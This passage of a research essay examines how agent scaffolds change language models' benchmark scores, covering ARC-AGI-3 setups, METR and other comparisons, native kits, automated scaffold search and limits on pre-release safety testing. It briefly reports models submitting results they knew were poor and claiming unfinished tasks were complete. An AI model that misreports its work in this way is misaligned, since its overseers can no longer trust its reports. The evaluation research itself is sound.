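|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

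The adapted setup added 36 points at maximum effort and 80 at low effort, and it cost less at every level. On the games that Astra solved with both setups, the adapted one used about half as many tokens. ARC Prize lists the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, at 100 per cent, but Faisal notes in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) that it reached this score only with the adapted setup. On the standard setup it scored 70.3 per cent, according to an ARC Prize figure that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

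These gains came from changing two settings rather than from a new scaffold. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) described the same two changes for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. With them, the model completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8 per cent in the official setup because the software discarded its reasoning after every action. ARC Prize replied that it leaves out each company's special features to keep the comparison between companies fair.

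The gap can therefore be described either as a gain from the adapted setup or as a loss from the standard one. The distinction matters little to a safety tester, because anyone who judged GPT-5.6 by its standard score would have underestimated what a customer could get from it by changing two settings.

Outsiders have also built scaffolds for these games. The Duck, from a team called Tufa Labs, won ARC Prize's first prize for open-source entries submitted by the end of June (ARC Prize, 2026). The scaffold runs a small open-weight model that plays by writing and running Python. Tufa Labs later won the year's competition with a score of 72.56 per cent, as Faisal reports.

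Another entry, described in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026), ran the open-weight model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next inside OpenAI's Codex. The agent tests guesses about a game in short bursts of actions and keeps confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in memory files. It scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard, running for nine hours on a single graphics card. ARC Prize lists another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 5.81 per cent in October on a different set of games, so the two scores are not directly comparable. The scaffold is also not the only reason for Frieder's score, because Frieder compressed the model through further training, and one of the two final entries used weights from reinforcement learning.

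### Small effects in 2026

METR returned to the question in February 2026 because people doubted results it had obtained with its own fairly plain scaffolds. It compared those scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI had put far more work into. METR measured the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes in about half of its attempts.

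METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, which is little more than the basic agent loop. It also ran GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, METR's own scaffold. Before each action in Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice, several others propose actions, and several more rate the proposals.

To check whether a difference between two scaffolds might be luck, METR resampled its results many times and compared the scaffolds in each sample. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 per cent of the samples, close to an even split. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5 per cent, which favours Triframe, but the difference was not statistically significant.

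The transcripts suggest that the commercial products gained no advantage because companies design them for programmers who check in often, while METR's tasks involved no human. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering further help, although there was no user to reply. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes made a plan, found at the last step that the result was poor, and submitted it anyway.

To test whether Claude Code needed more tokens, METR raised the budget from 8 million to 32 million per task, but the time horizon barely changed. METR did not test GPT-5-Codex, a version of the model that OpenAI trained for Codex and that might use the scaffold better. METR also thinks small changes to how it installed the two products could have moderately improved their results.

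Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. The success rates were close together, but the token counts were not:

| Scaffold | Solved, Qwen 3.6 Plus | Solved, MiniMax M2.5 | Tokens per solved task, Qwen | Tokens per solved task, MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,142 | 36,950 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | 841,201 | 843,286 |
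| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,147,740 | 1,546,977 |

The scaffolds differed by at most 8 points in success rate and by up to about fortyfold in tokens used. The success rates may be similar partly because Vats and Golev gave all three scaffolds nearly the same system prompt and the same four written skills. Scaffold builders also supply prompts and skills, so the experiment measured only the effect of the other parts, such as the tools, context handling and retry rules.

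The fortyfold figure is less certain than Vats and Golev suggest, because Goose's total probably leaves out much of the text that is resent at each turn. With the Qwen model, that total works out at about 13,500 tokens per task over 18 turns, or 750 a turn, compared with about 26,000 a turn for OpenCode. A scaffold that resends the instructions, tool definitions and history at every turn would normally use far more than 750. Vats and Golev took Goose's figure from a single total that the program reports, but for the other two scaffolds they added up prompt, output and cached tokens. They acknowledge this difference but consider the ratio sound. OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK, which they counted in the same way, differ by a factor of less than two.

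Another comparison, *What Does a Harness Buy? Tokens, Mostly* (2026), repeated its runs unchanged to see how much scores vary by chance. With the model GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code solved 22 of 45 hard software tasks in one run and 19 in another. mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold with one tool and no context management, solved 20 and 18. None of the three scaffolds in the study did best with every model.

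*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) found a moderate effect. It tested seven scaffolds on software repairs, running each scaffold three times with each of three models. The nanobot scaffold scored 10.3 points below the best one with Qwen 3.6-flash, but only 2.1 points below with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

### Why the results differ

Claude Opus 4.5 gained a lot from Claude Code in one comparison and nothing in another. Zhang and colleagues report that it solved 45.9 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, in a standard scaffold called SEAL, and 55.4 per cent in Claude Code. METR found no gain when it compared Claude Code with ReAct, but it used different tasks and a different baseline scaffold. METR already had some evidence that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct than in Triframe, so it was comparing Claude Code with the better of its two usual scaffolds.

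A simple scaffold can be a strong baseline. ReAct, a bare loop, and mini-SWE-agent, which has a single tool, both performed about as well as Claude Code. A baseline is weak when it lacks something the task requires. The standard ARC-AGI-3 setup discarded the model's reasoning in games that require learning from experience, and the minimal scaffold of Zhang and colleagues had no way to recover from a failed tool call.

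If a developer tests its model in a competent scaffold, an outsider's scaffold will probably add between nothing and 10 or 15 points on ordinary coding tasks. If the developer's scaffold has a gap of this kind, an outsider's can add several times as much, and the developer may not notice the gap until someone else fills it.

How much a scaffold adds also depends on the task. Even a crude scaffold gives a coding agent most of what it needs if it provides a terminal and the project's own tests. Games with hidden rules require more memory, which depends much more on the scaffold. The effect can also vary among coding tasks. In the experiment by Vats and Golev, OpenHands-SDK succeeded in 11 of 16 attempts (69 per cent) at tasks that called for writing a new program, while Goose and OpenCode each succeeded in 6 of 16 (38 per cent). Chance may explain part of this difference. On the two tasks about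 configuring a computer system, all three scaffolds failed every time with both models.

Scaffolds also seem to change the cost of a successful run more than the success rate. The hundredfold savings on HAL came at equal accuracy. Vats and Golev cite two scaffolds for Opus 4.5 that differed by 5.7 points in accuracy and by a factor of 65 in input tokens, a difference that a company paying for its own tokens would have to budget for.

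A scaffold that lowers the cost of each attempt can raise the chance of success for someone determined to achieve one difficult thing, because they can afford more attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*. If *s* is 0.05 and a scaffold costs a hundredth as much per attempt, the same money buys 100 attempts instead of one, and the chance of at least one success rises from 5 to 99.4 per cent. The true figure would be lower, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so real attempts are not independent. The person also has to recognise a success, which is easy with a program that either runs or crashes and hard with a plan that nobody can safely try.

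Several of the small results come from experiments that could not have detected a moderate effect. With 50 tasks, each task is worth 2 points. For the 8-point gap between Goose and OpenCode, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from no difference to 18 points. The interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so narrowing it from 18 points to 5 would take about 13 times as many tasks, or roughly 650. Terminal-Bench Pro, from which Vats and Golev drew their 50 tasks, has 400 in total. METR's 8-point gain in 2024 may likewise have been real. Results like these make a 30-point gain on similar tasks very unlikely, but they do not rule out a 5-point gain.

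Selective reporting pushes the published figures in the other direction. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI promoted GPT-6 Astra with a score of 99.9 per cent, when the same model scored 62.7 per cent in the test's own software. ARC Prize's results list puts GPT-5.6 at 7.78 per cent and GPT-6 at 99.95 per cent in the same column, although the first score comes from the standard setup and the second from the adapted one. On the standard setup alone, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent.

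People who build a better scaffold also have more reason to publish than people who try and fail. Zhang and colleagues collected eight published cases in which changing the scaffold affected results, and the results improved in all eight. They did not include METR's null result, which had come out three months earlier. In one of the eight cases, the software company Vercel cut an agent's tools from 15 to 2, and the agent's success rate rose from 80 to 100 per cent.

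A scaffold's score can also rise because its builder tuned it on the test. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, a program called Meta-Harness repeatedly rewrote one of the scaffolds, and that scaffold's scores rose with all three models. But Meta-Harness had used feedback from the same tasks that produced the final scores. The paper therefore warns against treating the gains as a fair win over the other scaffolds, which had not been tuned on those tasks.

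## Whether one scaffold works on many models, and on later ones

A public scaffold matters more if it also improves models its author never tried, including later ones. If *B*(*M*, *H*) is the score of model *M* in scaffold *H*, then replacing *H*₀ with *H*₁ changes the score by *B*(*M*, *H*₁) − *B*(*M*, *H*₀). The gain carries over if this difference stays positive when *M* changes. Many current scaffolds can run on several companies' models, but how much the score changes, and sometimes whether it rises or falls, depends on the model.

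### What makes a scaffold portable

Much of a scaffold doesn't depend on which model it runs. A test command produces the same output whichever model requested it, and any model that can call tools can read a tool definition in plain English. But companies use different formats for requests and replies, so scaffold builders write adapters, such as the connections that come with DeepSeek Harness, to translate between the scaffold's format and each company's.

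Adapters don't always work. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, had to patch one before Google's Gemini could use web search along with the scaffold's other tools. In the same experiment, Anthropic's service returned an error code that the published software library could not read, which spoiled more than 300 runs.

A scaffold can also work badly with a model it connects to. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) tested deepagents, a scaffold that works with several companies' models, on programming tasks. It solved 54.4 per cent of them with GPT-5.5, 50.0 per cent with Claude Opus 4.8 and 44.9 per cent with Gemini 3.5 Flash, but only 19.7 per cent with DeepSeek V3.2. Of the 80 DeepSeek runs, 30 ended in errors, 29 ran out of time and only 14 finished normally. Arjmandi did not test DeepSeek V3.2 in another scaffold, so the low score could reflect a weaker model, a poor fit with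 deepagents, or both.

Some scaffold improvements work on several models without adjustment. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, tested a scaffold that shortens older tool results as the context fills and steps in when the model repeats itself or stalls. On 169 software repairs, the number of complete solutions rose from 43 to 72. The unchanged scaffold also improved the results of three other models with different designs. Lewis had limited the context to 20,480 tokens, about a tenth of what Claude Haiku 4.5 accepts, so a model with a larger window might benefit only on much longer jobs. Zhang and colleagues cite a smaller gain from a sub-agent for searching code, which added 2.1 to 2.2 points to several models' scores on SWE-bench Pro. Any model can run short of context or fail to find the right file, which may be why these two fixes help different models.

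### What ties a scaffold to one model

Laboratories train models to act as agents by having them attempt tasks inside a scaffold and rewarding successful attempts. A model that has practised with one editing tool thousands of times may become better at using it than an equally good but unfamiliar one. The model may also come to rely on features of its training scaffold, such as how the scaffold reports errors or summarises a long conversation. An outsider can copy the tool's definition but not what the model learned from practising with it, which is stored in the model's weights.

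Researchers have begun to train the model and the scaffold together. In *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model learns both to solve tasks and to edit its own scaffold. On a text-classification test, it did about as well as a method that uses a frontier model to design the scaffold. A scaffold developed this way may work better with its own model than with others, but the comparison did not test that.

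### Tests of native scaffolds

If joint training had a large effect, models would usually do best in their own company's scaffold. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *AgencyBench*, found one striking example. They gave six models ten long jobs, such as building a board game in stages, and ran each model in their own scaffold and in the agent kits that Anthropic and OpenAI publish. The average scores, in per cent, were:

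| Model | AgencyBench scaffold | Anthropic's kit | OpenAI's kit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.8 | 71.3 | 47.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.4 | 53.5 | 58.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.3 | 45.9 | 46.9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 50.5 | 44.6 | 37.7 |
| MiniMax M2 | 45.8 | 54.4 | 43.0 |
| GLM-4.6 | 33.6 | 44.2 | 36.0 |

Claude Opus 4.5 gained 20.5 points in Anthropic's kit, while GPT-5.2 gained 1.3 in OpenAI's. Two open-weight models from other companies, GLM-4.6 and MiniMax M2, gained 10.6 and 8.6 points in Anthropic's kit. Li and colleagues suggest that the kit's prompts may suit these models, or that their makers may have trained them to work with it. A third open-weight model, Kimi K2 Thinking, did worse in both companies' kits. The test had only ten jobs, so one job going from complete failure to full marks would raise a model's average by 10 points, and the small differences in the table mean little.

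Arjmandi made a larger comparison on private code and recent contest problems, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training. Each agent attempted 80 tasks twice. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8 per cent in Anthropic's kit and 50.0 per cent in deepagents. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6 per cent in OpenAI's kit and 54.4 per cent in deepagents. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the margins of error allow for a difference of several points either way.

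The near-tie for Claude hides two opposite results. On 61 tasks that involved changing an existing code base, Anthropic's kit scored 9.0 points lower than deepagents. On 19 contest problems it scored 23.7 points higher. Weighting each difference by its number of tasks gives the overall figure:

(61/80) × (−9.0) + (19/80) × 23.7 ≈ −1.2 points.

A reversal this large would rarely occur by chance (*p* = 0.003), but Arjmandi chose how to divide the tasks after seeing the results, and says a new experiment should test the pattern. GPT-5.5 showed no reversal, because it solved every contest problem in both scaffolds. If the pattern for Claude is real, a developer that tested the model only on contest problems would conclude that third-party scaffolds make it weaker, even though deepagents made it stronger on ordinary repairs.

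Other comparisons find that the better scaffold depends on the task. In *TransHarness*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran three open-weight models in their native scaffolds and in simple generic ones. In the native scaffold, all three scored 2.4 to 9.7 points lower on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, but 1.1 to 5.6 points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks. The generic scaffold was different for each test, which may explain part of the reversal. In *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), which measures how well models can improve a scaffold, the native scaffold did better than OpenCode in 10 of 20 comparisons and better than mini-SWE-agent in 6 of 20. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compared three models on 36 long tasks in AI research. The models' overall results were similar in Claude Code, their native scaffolds and OpenCode, and their ranking was the same in all three.

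How well a scaffold performs depends as much on the model as on the task. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model and led by 14 with another. For most pairings, though, switching scaffolds changed about as many task outcomes as rerunning the same one.

Outside scaffolds have sometimes done much better than the native one. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) lists scores for ten scaffolds running Claude Opus 4.6 on an earlier version of Terminal-Bench. Claude Code, the native scaffold, came last with 58.0 per cent, and an outside product called ForgeCode came first with 81.8 per cent. Lee and colleagues could not reproduce ForgeCode's score from its public code. Several teams also tune their scaffolds to these 89 tasks, so the gap would probably be smaller on new ones. Even so, a model trained inside its native scaffold can work well in others.

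### Automated search for better scaffolds

A scaffold is a program, and language models can write programs, so researchers have used models to design scaffolds. The search is itself a loop:

1. Start with one or more working scaffolds and score them on a set of tasks.
2. Show a model the existing scaffolds and their scores, and ask it to write a new version.
3. Run the new version on the tasks. If it crashes, let the model try to repair it.
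4. Store the new version with its score, then return to step 2.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, take the best version and test it on tasks that the search did not use.

In the simplest search, each new version replaces the old one only if it scores higher. The main systems also keep many weaker versions, because a change that lowers the score may lead to a better design later.

In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2024), Hu, Lu and Clune used GPT-4 to write scaffolds for the cheaper GPT-3.5. They supplied a framework of basic functions, under 100 lines long, and ran the search for 25 rounds on small grid puzzles from the ARC test. In the third round, GPT-4 produced a scaffold that collects several answers, refines each one and combines the best. Many later designs built on that idea.

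*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a programming agent that edits its own code, so an improvement in its programming can help with the next edit. It began as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. Over 80 rounds it added more precise editing and a step that makes several attempts and picks the best. Its score on software repairs rose from 20 to 50 per cent. A run took about two weeks.

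Meta-Harness, from 2026, gives the searching model far more information. The search agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.6, can read the code, the scores and the full record of every earlier attempt, including each prompt and tool result. One evaluation can produce 10 million tokens of records, so the agent searches for relevant passages instead of reading everything. On a text-classification task, the median scaffold scored 50.0 per cent when the agent had these records and 34.6 per cent when it had only the earlier code and scores. A typical run tries about 60 scaffolds and takes a few hours.

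### Moving the results to other models and tasks

Hu and colleagues took the three best scaffolds they had found with GPT-3.5 and ran them on other models. The table compares their scores, in per cent, with the best of five scaffolds that people had designed:

| Scaffold | GPT-3.5 | Claude Haiku | GPT-4 | Claude Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human design for that model | 8.0 | 6.3 | 23.0 | 39.3 |
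| Structured Feedback and Ensemble | 13.7 | 5.0 | 30.0 | 38.7 |
| Hierarchical Committee Reinforcement | 13.3 | 8.3 | 32.3 | 39.7 |
| Dynamic Memory and Refinement | 12.7 | 9.7 | 37.0 | 48.3 |

Hu and colleagues write that the discovered scaffolds consistently beat the human designs, but the one that came first on GPT-3.5 fell slightly behind on both Claude models. The one that came third on GPT-3.5 was the best on every other model. It led the best human design by 4.7 points on GPT-3.5, 14.0 on GPT-4 and 9.0 on Claude Sonnet, so the gain did not shrink on the stronger models. Someone who chose a scaffold by its GPT-3.5 score would therefore have chosen the wrong one for the newer models. Hu and colleagues think GPT-3.5 needed elaborate feedback because it judged its own answers poorly, while the stronger models did better with simpler feedback and more rounds of refinement.

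The scaffold from *Darwin Gödel Machine* also improved models that the search had not used. OpenAI's o3-mini rose from 23.0 to 33.0 per cent on 200 software repairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model than the one in the search, rose from 19.0 to 59.5 per cent, a gain of 40.5 points compared with 30 for the original model. However, the starting scaffold was deliberately plain, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have gained less if the starting scaffold had been good.

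Lee and colleagues tested whether a scaffold for olympiad mathematics transfers between models. The scaffold finds similar solved problems and shows them to the model. They chose it by its results on one open-weight model, then ran it on that model and four others. All five scored higher on new problems, by 1.6 to 8.7 points (4.7 on average). An ordinary keyword search of the same solved problems added 3.4 points on average, so the scaffold's automated design accounted for only about 1.3 points of the average gain.

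A scaffold that works on other models may still fail on other tasks. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) used one set of Terminal-Bench tasks to search for new scaffolds and another to test them. Across three models, the new scaffolds changed the score by −1.4 to +1.2 points, averaging zero. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) traces much of the reported gain in many settings to fitting the scaffold to the search tasks and using more computation on each task. Extra computation can help someone willing to pay for it, but a gain from it does not show that the search found a better design.

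Xia and colleagues explain why a good agent is hard to improve. Suppose an agent solves a share *p* of its tasks. A new scaffold rescues a share *r* of the tasks the agent used to fail, and spoils a share *q* of those it used to solve. The success rate changes by

(1 − *p*)*r* − *pq*,

which is positive only if *q* < *r*(1 − *p*)/*p*. An agent that solves half its tasks gains as long as *q* is smaller than *r*. An agent that solves 90 per cent gains only if *q* is less than a ninth of *r*.

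This happened when they used Meta-Harness to improve a simple scaffold for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The new scaffold scored higher on the tasks used for the search, but on DeepSWE the score fell from 73.2 to 69.0 per cent. With the new scaffold, the model solved about 47 per cent of the DeepSWE tasks it had failed before, but failed about 23 per cent of those it had solved. Given the first figure, the score falls whenever the second is above 17 per cent.

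Xia and colleagues designed their own search to avoid such damage. It leaves the base scaffold in place and adds reminders that appear only in certain situations, such as one to check the original requirements before finishing. The reminders raised the average score in all 12 combinations of model, scaffold and test, by 1.1 to 7.9 points, although the search had used neither test. With the reminders, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 76.4 per cent on DeepSWE and 95.5 per cent on Terminal-Bench, compared with 74.0 and 89.9 per cent for GPT-6 Astra in generic scaffolds. The search ran separately for each pair of model and scaffold, so the results show that the method works on several models but don't show whether one model's reminders would help another.

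### Whether stronger models make scaffolds unnecessary

McAteer (2026) argues in *The Evolution of the Agent Harness* that models "keep absorbing the harness into their weights". In 2022, the ReAct scaffold used prompts to make a model alternate between reasoning and acting. Laboratories have since trained models to do this without the prompts, so engineers can delete the parts of a scaffold that the model no longer needs. McAteer expects the remaining parts will mainly help people follow and direct the agent's work.

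A scaffold can supply control that very small models have not learned in training. *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) describes a scaffold for models that run on a home computer. A two-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 scored 0.821 out of 1 in this scaffold, compared with 0.271 in the best of three other open-source scaffolds. In the other scaffolds, the models often abandoned a task early or never started it. Mingbird checks the working folder itself and rejects a model's claim that it has finished if the files fail the check. Putting the same instruction in the prompt did not close the gap. Wang and Huang argue that larger models supply most of this control themselves, but their study does not establish how the benefit changes with model size, and they wrote both the scaffold and the tasks.

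There is some evidence of the same trend among frontier models. Ramp, a business-software company, ran coding models in their native scaffolds and in a generic one with only a command-line tool. The blogger micjm (2026), in *Smart models probably don't need their own harness*, compared the change in each model's score with its rating on a general index of ability. These are the three models that lost most in the generic scaffold and the three that lost least:

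| Model | Ability index | Native scaffold | Generic scaffold | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 52.4% | 42.6% | −9.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 64.4% | 55.4% | −9.0 |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 58.6% | 57.8% | −0.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 70.4% | 60.6% | −9.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 | 67.8% | 71.2% | +3.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.4% | 73.0% | −0.4 |

The two strongest models in the table lost almost nothing or gained. Across all 13 models in the analysis, the index accounts for about 30 per cent of the variation in the change, and a trend this strong would appear by chance about one time in twenty. Ability is not the only factor, since Muse Wonder and GPT-6.1 Terra have almost the same rating but lost 0.8 and 9.8 points. The two Claude models also come from one company, whose native scaffold may add less than its competitors' scaffolds do.

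Starace tested the idea more directly and registered the predictions before collecting data. One prediction was that the choice of scaffold would matter less for stronger models. Five models answered 139 questions from GAIA, a test of research and other general tasks, in three scaffolds. ReAct was the baseline. The second scaffold had the model act as a planner, a worker and a reviewer, and the third had it write a complete plan before doing anything. The gaps between each model's best and worst scaffold, in percentage points, were:

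| Model | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

On the easier questions, the gap shrank from Haiku, the smallest of the three Anthropic models, to Opus, the largest. On the harder questions, Opus had the largest gap of all, scoring 84 per cent in its best scaffold and 56 per cent in ReAct. Starace therefore rejected the prediction. But GPT-5.5, another frontier model, depended little on the scaffold at either level of difficulty.

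The 28-point figure leaves out runs that failed because of Anthropic's unreadable error code. If those runs count as wrong answers, the gap for Opus falls to 14 points and Haiku has the largest gap on the harder questions. The ReAct scaffold also had different tools: a web browser instead of web search, and no text editor. The two planning scaffolds shared the same tools and helped Opus by nearly the same amount, so the tools may explain much of their advantage over ReAct. That would still be an effect of the scaffold, but not of planning. Starace also turned off the models' extended reasoning, which might otherwise have done some of the planning. The study shows that a strong model can still depend heavily on its scaffold, but it is weak evidence that dependence grows with ability.

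There is fairly good evidence that today's scaffolds will become redundant as models improve. Prompts that tell a model to reason step by step matter less once training has taught it to do so, and Ramp's strongest models needed little beyond a command line. People on both sides of this debate often confuse this claim with the claim that no future scaffold will help. A tie between a native scaffold and a generic one shows only that the native one added nothing on those tasks. A third scaffold could still beat both, as ForgeCode and others beat Claude Code on Terminal-Bench.

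The choice of test can also make a scaffold look redundant. An agent that already solves 95 per cent of a test can gain at most 5 points from any scaffold. This may partly explain why the gap for Opus was small on the easier GAIA questions and large on the harder ones. On ARC-AGI-3, where the standard setup left more room for improvement, even GPT-6 Astra gained a great deal from the adapted setup.

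Training a model cannot replace every part of its scaffold. It can teach the model when to take notes or run a test, but other software has to store the notes and run the test. Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that a better model makes fewer mistakes but can correct a failed action only if the scaffold reports the failure. They add that Anthropic redesigned parts of Claude Code, rather than removing them, as its models improved. They also cite an automated search that raised GPT-5.4's score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7 to 77.0 per cent.

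Better models can even make an old design more useful. McAteer gives the example of a task with 20 steps, all of which must succeed. If each step succeeds 95 per cent of the time, the whole task succeeds about 36 per cent of the time (0.95²⁰). At 99 per cent per step, that rises to about 82 per cent (0.99²⁰). AutoGPT ran GPT-4 in a long unsupervised loop in 2023, but the model made too many errors for this to work well. Two years later, Claude Code used a similar loop successfully, with better tools and a much more reliable model.

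## Why a developer cannot predict what others will build

OpenAI's safety tests of GPT-4 could not have covered AutoGPT, which became public only after the model's release. Other developers have the same difficulty, because most of the scaffolds that people will attach to a model do not exist when its developer tests it. The argument that a developer cannot foresee their effects has five parts:

1. A test covers only the scaffolds that the testers tried, so it gives a lower bound on what the model can do.
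2. Many outsiders build scaffolds, and the best of many attempts beats the typical one.
3. A scaffold's effect depends on the model and the task.
4. New tools, cheaper inference and automated search arrive after release.
5. An improvement made for honest work can also make a model better at causing harm.

All five are at least partly true, but they do not all make the same thing unpredictable.

### Lower bounds and kinds of capability

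Suppose testers run a model *M* in a set of scaffolds *T*, and *S* is the set of all scaffolds that anyone could build. Then

max *B*(*M*, *H*) for *H* in *T* ≤ max *B*(*M*, *H*) for *H* in *S*,

because *T* is part of *S*. Trying one more scaffold can raise the left side but cannot lower it.

The gap between a simple scaffold and the best public one can be large. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a command line, a Python shell and a file editor, with a limit of 50 messages per attempt. It solved about 33 per cent of the software repairs in the SWE-bench Verified test. The best public scaffold known to use the same model solved 62.2 per cent. The top scaffolds on such tests often use more computation, as well as prompts written for the test, so the gap would probably be smaller on other work.

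The inequality applies to true success rates, but a measured score can be too high, through luck or because the model saw the answers in training. The inequality also doesn't show how far a result is below the maximum. A result of 33 per cent is consistent with a maximum of 34 or 100 per cent. The inequality therefore proves that a developer may have underestimated its model, but not that the error is big enough to matter.

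Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, proposed some useful terms for this gap in 2023. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, start from a system's *affordances*, the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world. They then define three kinds of capability:

- **Absolute capabilities** are everything the system could do with any imaginable affordances. A chatbot whose weights sit unused in storage still has the absolute capability to chat.
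- **Contextual capabilities** are what it can do now, with the affordances it has. A model without an internet connection is not contextually capable of browsing the web.
- **Reachable capabilities** also include what it could do with affordances it can obtain for itself. GPT-4 might fail to add two six-digit numbers, but with a web browser it could find a calculator.

A safety test measures contextual capabilities in the testers' own setup. A new scaffold can expand these capabilities without changing the model's weights, so even an accurate test result may not predict what the model will do for a customer. No test can measure absolute capabilities directly, because they include what the model could do with every possible set of affordances. Reachable capabilities matter more now that agents can use terminals, because an agent with a terminal and internet access could download and run a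 skill or scaffold that someone else published.

The framework is less clear about scaffolds themselves. Sharkey and colleagues count scaffolding prompts as part of the AI system but also list scaffolding among the affordances. If a scaffold is part of the system, a new scaffold makes a new, untested system. If it is an affordance, the system is unchanged, and people may assume the old test still applies.

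### The best of many attempts

A developer has few testers compared with the number of outsiders who will later work on its model. Williams and colleagues expect the number of downstream developers to keep growing as the tools become easier to use. Many of them also know a field, such as medicine or finance, better than the upstream developer does, so they will try things its testers would not think of.

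A simple calculation shows how much numbers alone can matter. Suppose that each new scaffold changes a model's score by a random amount, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 points. Half of the scaffolds then make the model worse, and about two-thirds change its score by less than 5 points. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, approximate the expected largest of *n* independent draws, in standard deviations, as

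(0.2069 ln(ln *n*) + 0.942)⁴.

Multiplying by 5 gives the expected gain from the best scaffold:

| Scaffolds tried | Best, in standard deviations | Best, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.7 |
| 100 | 2.50 | 12.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 16.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.86 | 19.3 |

A developer that tried 10 scaffolds would expect the best one to add about 8 points. Outsiders who tried 1,000 would expect about 16, even if none of them was more skilled than the developer's own staff. Another 9,000 attempts would add only 3 more points.

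Real scaffolds are not independent, because most use the same basic loop and similar tools, and builders copy one another. If every pair of effects has correlation *ρ*, the expected best effect is multiplied by √(1 − *ρ*). For 1,000 scaffolds, a correlation of 0.5 lowers it from 16.2 to 11.5 points, and a correlation of 0.8 lowers it to 7.2.

Scores also have a ceiling, so a model that already solves 90 per cent of a test cannot gain 16 points. If a scaffold adds a fixed amount to the logit of the score rather than to the score itself, one that raises a model from 50 to 66 per cent would raise another from 90 to only about 94.5 per cent.

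Outsiders also have to recognise the best scaffold. On a test with 50 tasks, a score near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 7 points. If people picked the scaffold with the highest of 1,000 such scores, it would appear to add about 28 points, but on average only about 9 of those points would be real.

These three corrections all make the outsiders' advantage smaller, but assuming a normal distribution may understate it. With a standard deviation of 5 points, a gain of 80 points, like the largest one on ARC-AGI-3, would be 16 standard deviations from the mean and would in practice never happen. It happened because the adapted setup restored something the games required, whereas most scaffolds only rearrange functions the model already had. A developer that estimated the spread from ordinary coding scaffolds would not predict such a gain.

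If the assumptions did hold, the developer could predict the best result quite well, because the best of 1,000 independent draws has a standard deviation of less than 2 points, compared with 5 for a single draw. So the number of outsiders does not by itself make the largest gain unpredictable. Prediction is hard mainly because nobody knows how widely the effects vary, or how often a scaffold supplies something that was missing.

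### Combinations of model, scaffold and task

A developer could learn the spread from past results if a scaffold's effect carried over from one model or task to the next. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, tested this with nearly 30,000 attempts at tasks from the nine tests on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. They estimated how far two scaffolds would agree on the ranking of the same models. When a test has many tasks, their measure is approximately

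*V*(model) / (*V*(model) + *V*(fit)),

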